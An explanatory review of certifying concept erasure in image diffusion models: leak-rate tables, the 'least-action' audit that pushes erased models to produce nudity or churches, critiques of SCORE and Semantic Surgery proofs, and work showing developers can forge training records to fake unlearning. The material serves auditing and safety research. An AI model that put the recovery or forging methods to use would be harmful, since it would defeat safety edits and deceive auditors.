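| Model | Explicit prompts | I2P prompts | Explicit, share of original | I2P, share of original |
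|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.2% | 19.7% | 100% | 100% |
| SLD | 85.5% | 14.1% | 97% | 72% |
| UCE | 16.4% | 9.9% | 19% | 50% |
| ESD | 9.8% | 1.9% | 11% | 10% |
| RECE | 1.4% | 1.4% | 2% | 7% |

SLD's leak rate is 14.1% on the I2P prompts and 85.5% on the explicit prompts. Most of this sixfold difference comes from the prompts, since the original model's rate also rises by a factor of 4.5. SLD removes about a quarter of the nudity on I2P and almost none on the explicit prompts. Zhu attributes the difference to SLD's guidance, which suppresses nudity mainly for prompts similar to those its developers used to tune it. This may explain part of the difference.

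Zhu describes the methods that edit weights as stable across the two prompt sets, I2P and explicit prompts. RECE's raw nudity rate is stable, but ESD's rises fivefold. UCE's raw rate is lower on I2P, but it leaves half of the original model's nudity there, compared with a fifth on explicit prompts. A certificate should therefore include the original model's rate.

The choice of detector matters just as much. NudeNet flagged 85.5% of the SLD images, while another nudity classifier, which judges the whole image, flagged 43.1% of them. Both detectors ranked the methods in the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than any single rate.

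Clopper–Pearson intervals account for chance in sampling but not for detector errors. If a detector finds a share $q$ of the real cases and correctly clears a share $r$ of the other images, an observed rate $p$ corresponds to a true rate of

$$p_{\text{true}}=\frac{p+r-1}{q+r-1}$$

If the detector has sensitivity $q=0.90$ and specificity $r=0.99$, RECE's 1.4% detection rate corrects to (0.014 − 0.01) / 0.89, or about 0.45%. If $r$ is 0.98, false alarms alone could account for every detection. Zhu reports that RECE leaks in at least 0.9% of images, but the interval supports that minimum only for the share of images flagged, and some flagged images may not show nudity.

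The choice of detection rule may also partly explain why two tests of UCE got such different results for churches. Zhu found churches in 85.9% of images after UCE, whereas an earlier test found them in 8.4%. Zhu counted a church anywhere in the classifier's top five labels, while the earlier test counted only the top label. The two tests may also have used different UCE edits.

### How hard must the model be pushed?

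Measuring a probability far below $3/n$ by direct sampling takes an enormous number of samples. Zhu therefore proposes a "least-action" audit, which looks for the smallest push that makes the erased model generate the concept. If a small push is enough, that suggests the concept is close to what the model already tends to produce.

The idea rests on an exact identity. Let $P$ be the probability distribution of the model's generation paths and $E$ the event that the finished image shows the concept. Now keep only the paths that end in $E$ and call their distribution $Q^*$. On those paths, $Q^*$ is larger than $P$ by a factor of $1/P(E)$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of this factor, is therefore

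$$\mathrm{KL}(Q^*\Vert P)=-\log P(E)$$

Zhu calls this quantity the barrier. If the model draws the concept in 1% of images, the barrier is 4.6. A push $u_t$ added to the random noise during generation changes $P$ into another distribution $Q$, and the divergence between the two is the average energy of the push:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)=\mathbb{E}_Q\Big[\tfrac12\int\lVert u_t\rVert^2\,dt\Big]$$

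The cheapest push that always produces the concept therefore has an energy equal to the barrier.

In practice, Zhu searches for one push per sampling step by minimising

$$\Delta S=\min_u\Big[\tfrac12\sum_t\lVert u_t\rVert^2\Delta t+\lambda\max\big(0,\;\tau-h(z_0)\big)\Big]$$

where $h(z_0)$ is a detector's score for the finished picture and $\tau$ is the score it must reach. The second term is a penalty for missing that score, with strength $\lambda$. The model's weights stay fixed, and the prompt still names the concept.

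An optimiser can fool a single detector, so Zhu requires two to agree. CLIP must match the picture to the concept, and DINOv2, an image network trained differently, must place it closer to example pictures of the concept than to other pictures. The combined score is the lower of the two networks' scores, each measured from its own threshold, so a high score from CLIP can't make up for a low one from DINOv2. This makes false successes less likely, but the search optimises against both detectors and could still find an image that fools them.

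### What the least-action audit shows

Zhu compared barriers with leak rates in 18 cases, each a combination of a concept and an erasure method. Separate detectors measured the leak rates. The rank correlation was −0.76, where −1 would mean that a higher barrier always went with a lower leak rate. In all 18 comparisons between two methods that had erased the same concept, the method with the higher barrier leaked less.

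Eleven of those comparisons involve SLD, which has a barrier near zero and leaks almost as much as the original model, so any sensible measure would rank it last. The other seven comparisons are also all correct. ESD appears only in the nudity cases, so the results for objects compare just UCE, RECE and SLD.

The barrier's value can't be used as a probability. The table shows the leak rate that each nudity barrier would imply if the identity held for the estimate.

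| Model | Estimated barrier | Implied leak rate | Measured leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 3.9 | 2% | 16.4% |
| ESD | 75.5 | about $10^{-33}$ | 9.8% |
| RECE | 224.5 | below $10^{-97}$ | 1.4% |

The different detectors used in the audit and the measurement are unlikely to explain gaps this large. A more likely cause is that the search stops at pushes much stronger than necessary. With 2.5 times the optimisation effort, the barrier for parachutes after UCE fell from 156 to 94, and other barriers also fell by roughly 40% to 50%. Restarting the search from a different seed changed the result by 8 to 38. Zhu therefore bases all claims on rankings.

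Even a perfect search wouldn't return the exact barrier, because Zhu's solver turns off the random noise and only requires the push to work without it. Suppose generation produced a single number from a standard normal distribution and the concept appeared above 3. The probability is 0.135%, so the true barrier is 6.6. A constant push of 3 just reaches the threshold without noise, so a perfect search would return $3^2/2=4.5$, even though that push succeeds only half the time with noise.

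A high barrier therefore doesn't certify that a concept is gone, because the search may have missed an easier path, just as a text attack may miss a working prompt. Text attacks still recover the concept from some models with high barriers. A low barrier is stronger evidence, in this case that the concept remains, because it comes with an image the tester can inspect. The audit still needs a negative control, because the push itself may supply the concept.

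A much simpler measure, the distance between the original and edited cross-attention weights, $\lVert W'-W\rVert$, also predicts the rankings about as well. When Zhu used the other concepts to predict how methods would rank on a new one, this distance ordered 18 of 19 pairs correctly and the barrier ordered 18 of 18. The audit has some practical advantages, since the distance requires the original weights and is always zero for SLD. But on these cases the audit hasn't been shown to predict leakage better than the distance does.

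The pushes did help repair models. Zhu learned text embeddings for pictures that the audit or ordinary sampling had produced, then erased those embeddings too. UCE's nudity rate fell from 16.2% to 0 in 1,500 images with new seeds, while erasing the same number of random directions reduced the rate to 1.4%. On RECE's church model, the repair lowered the leak rate from 7.1% to 2.1%, while erasing random directions raised it to 8.8%.

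The repaired nudity model's clean result also depends on the detector. NudeNet flagged none of the 1,500 images, but the second detector flagged two (0.13%). The upper limit on the rate of flagged images is about 0.48% with the second detector, nearly twice the 0.25% with NudeNet.

Zhu also tested a way to estimate probabilities too small for direct sampling. The method samples with the push on, which makes the rare event common, then weights each result to correct for the push. In a two-dimensional toy model, it estimated a probability of $2.9\times10^{-9}$ for an event that never occurred in 200,000 ordinary samples. Zhu didn't use it to certify an erased image model. Doing so would require great care, because a push toward one kind of church could miss other kinds and make the estimate too low.

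The study is a single-author preprint, and its main results are for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Zhu also found the expected pattern for two objects in a smaller model derived from Stable Diffusion. Models such as FLUX, which generate images through a different, normally deterministic process, would need a new definition of the barrier.

### What the mathematical guarantees assume

Some developers claim to prove that their method removes a concept. Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, do this for a method called SCORE. They let $C$ be 1 if a prompt contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and $X$ be the generated picture. SCORE trains the image model against a discriminator, a network that tries to guess $C$ from $X$. If even the best possible discriminator can only guess at random, the pictures contain no information about $C$:

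$$P(X\mid C=1)=P(X\mid C=0), \qquad I(C;X)=0$$

$I(C;X)$ is the mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about the other.

This is a statement about prompts, so it can't certify that the pictures are free of the concept. A model that drew churches in 30% of images regardless of the prompt would satisfy both equations. The equations also average over many prompts. If one prompt in a million always produced a church, the average would barely change, but anyone who found that prompt could use it to produce churches every time. Fu and colleagues argue that independence carries over to any set of adversarial prompts, but that doesn't follow, because each new prompt has its own distribution of pictures.

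The proof also assumes that training converges fully and that the discriminator is the best possible. Nobody can confirm these assumptions for a real network. If the discriminator does no better than chance, the pictures may contain no information about the prompt, or the discriminator may be too weak to find it. A tester can train stronger discriminators, and if one succeeded, it would refute the claim that the concept is gone. But as with any failed search, repeated failure wouldn't prove that there is nothing to find.

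There is also an error in the bound that Fu and colleagues print for leftover information. If $e^*$ is the best discriminator's error rate, they give

$$I(C;X)\le\log\frac{1}{1-2e^*}$$

and state that the leakage vanishes as $e^*$ approaches 0.5. The right-hand side actually grows without limit. At $e^*=0.49$ it is about 3.9, although a yes-or-no variable can carry at most 0.69 in the same units. A standard inequality gives a bound that does shrink to zero, $(1-2e^*)\log 2$ when both kinds of prompt are equally common, so this error is repairable. The assumptions would remain.

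Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Surgery*, prove a more specific bound for a method that edits the prompt's embedding before generation. They estimate how strongly the prompt contains the concept, on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtract a matching multiple of the concept's direction $\Delta e$. Their bound on the probability that the picture shows the concept is

$$g(e')\le\lambda\,\big(\xi+\delta\,\lVert\Delta e\rVert\big)$$

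plus a small allowance for prompts that the estimator misjudges. Here $e'$ is the edited embedding, $\delta$ is the error in the estimate and $\xi$ is the error from treating removal as simple subtraction. The factor $\lambda$ limits how fast the probability can change as the embedding changes.

Xiong and colleagues tested the assumption that the estimator can tell prompts with the concept from prompts without it. They used groups of 100 generated prompts per concept, including synonyms, and found good separation. But those prompts are ordinary phrases, and an attacker would look for a string that evokes a church without resembling the word. The method's success in experiments supports the subtraction assumption only indirectly, and Xiong and colleagues assume that a suitable $\lambda$ exists.

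Without values for $\xi$ and $\lambda$, we can't compute the bound. If the bracket came to 0.2, then $\lambda=0.1$ would limit the probability to 2%, while $\lambda=10$ would give a limit of 200%, which is useless because no probability exceeds 100%.

The proof also assumes that the probability of producing the concept is zero once the prompt no longer contains it. But in the same paper, after trees had been erased, the prompt "a road" still produced them because the model associates roads with trees. The bound should therefore include this probability. In practice, Xiong and colleagues use a detector that checks the finished picture and triggers a stronger edit if it finds the concept. As with SLD, someone who has the weights can leave out both the edit and the detector.

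*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves results for a different task, removing an attribute such as gender from a fixed collection of word vectors. Let $A$ be the attribute, $X$ the original vector and $Z$ the edited one. Perfect erasure means $I(Z;A)=0$, and the paper shows that the edited vectors can then keep at most

$$I(Z;X)\le H(X\mid A)$$

where $H(X\mid A)$ is the uncertainty about the vector that remains when the attribute is known. Take eight equally likely vectors, four labelled male and four female. The vectors carry three bits of information, one of which is gender. Pairing each male vector with a female one and giving both the same new vector removes gender completely and keeps the other two bits.

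The proof assumes a finite set of vectors in which each belongs to exactly one group. The owner of a word list can check this by going through the list. Nobody can check every latent and prompt of an image generator, and an image of a blurred tower may or may not count as a church. The theorem is therefore sound in its setting but can't certify that an image model has lost a concept.

### Comparing with a model trained again

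A model retrained without the concept provides a realistic baseline, so a tester doesn't have to show that the erased model's probability of producing the concept is zero. Suppose a detector labels 8 of 1,500 images from a model trained without churches as churches, and 12 of 1,500 from the erased model. Chance could easily explain the difference. A tester can set an acceptable margin in advance and repeat the comparison for other prompts and probes.

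One reference model may not be enough. Two training runs on the same data can give different weights because they start from different random values and use the data in a different order. Several reference models would show how much variation is normal, but they would add to the already high cost of retraining.

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes SISA, a form of retraining that takes less computation. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains a network on each and combines the networks' outputs. To delete one photograph, the developer retrains only the network that used it. With 20 equal parts, that takes about 95% less computation than retraining all the networks. Deleting every photograph of a church would save nothing, because churches probably appear in every part of a large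 image collection and every network would have to be retrained.

Because retraining is expensive, many developers instead adjust the existing weights to approximate what retraining would have produced. They often support their claim of removal by showing that the adjusted model is close to a retrained one. Thudi and colleagues argue that this closeness can't prove the developer removed anything.

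### Why the weights can't prove removal

Thudi and colleagues consider a dishonest developer who wants to claim that a model never used a certain training example, without changing the model. Training usually proceeds in small batches. At each step, the developer computes how each example in the batch would change the weights and applies the average:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\nabla L(w_t,x_i)$$

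Here $b$ is the batch size, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss. Different batches can have the same average gradient. If two examples have gradients of 1 and 5 for some weight, the average is 3, the same as for gradients of 2 and 4.

The developer can therefore keep every set of weights saved during training and replace only the record of which examples produced each step. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. The forged record passes if each step is reproducible to within a small error $\varepsilon$:

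$$\lVert w_{t+1}-g(w_t,\tilde x_t)\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

where $\tilde x_t$ is the substitute batch and $g$ is the ordinary training step. The verifier has to allow some error because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware. The same final weights now have two plausible histories, one with the deleted example and one without it, so neither the weights nor the training record can settle which is true.

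Larger batches make forging easier. If $\sigma^2$ is the total variance of a single example's update, the chance that a batch's update differs from the overall mean by at least $\varepsilon$ is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}$$

With $\sigma^2=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this limit is 10% for a batch of 1,000 and 1% for a batch of 10,000. Large batches from the same source therefore tend to produce nearly the same update, so a substitute is easy to find.

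The researchers tested the idea on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They drew many random batches without the deleted example and kept the one that came closest to reproducing the recorded step. With batches of 1,000, the error was about $10^{-6}$. Even when they drew the substitutes from only 1,000 training examples, the error stayed below $10^{-4}$. They describe these results as initial. A verifier with stricter checks might catch such a forgery.

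The argument applies less directly to a concept than to one example. It assumes that the original and substitute examples come from the same distribution, but a collection without churches has a different distribution from one that includes them. If church pictures push the weights in a distinctive direction, pictures of barns and castles may not be able to push them the same way. The experiment removed one example at a time, so it doesn't show whether someone could forge the absence of a whole concept.

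Forging also concerns the model's training history more than its abilities. It can undermine a developer's claim that they never trained on a particular photograph of a church, but it can't hide a church that a probe has already recovered. Whether a model can draw a church depends on its present weights and how someone runs it, regardless of which data produced those weights.

Later researchers were similarly pessimistic about verification. In *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024), Zhang, Chen and colleagues sort existing checks into two types and present two procedures that evade both while keeping the information the provider claims to have removed. According to the survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a provider that controls the whole training process can alter the training data or logs to evade checks of the weights, and fine-tune the final model to pass checks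 of its behaviour.

### Certify the procedure or the model?

Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only auditable claim a developer can make about unlearning is that they ran a particular algorithm. An outside auditor would have to confirm both that the algorithm removes the influence of the data and that the developer used it. Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computation, a family of techniques for proving that a computer carried out a stated calculation, as a promising way to make the second check, but they don't present a working system.

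Certifying the procedure could support a broader claim than testing, because it doesn't depend on which prompts or noises a tester tried. But it establishes only what the procedure guarantees. Suppose the developer promises to remove all church pictures and retrain, and a million training pictures show churches. A filter that finds 99% of them leaves 10,000. An auditor could truthfully certify that the developer ran the filter and retrained on the remaining pictures, and the new model might still draw churches well.

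Certification by sampling measures what the model actually produces, including the effects of missed training pictures, but only for the stated prompts, sampler and detector. The auditor does not have to trust the developer's account of the training, but must be able to confirm that the tested system is the one in use. For SLD, that system includes the code around the network.

The choice depends on what the developer has promised. A photographer who wants their pictures removed from the training data needs evidence about the procedure, because a model that no longer copies their work may still have learned from it. A company that promises its website will almost never show nudity needs to measure the leak rate for the prompts people use there, and measure it again whenever it changes the model, the sampler or the filters. If a model's weights are public, neither kind of certificate rules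 out someone later finding an input that produces the concept or teaching it to the model again.
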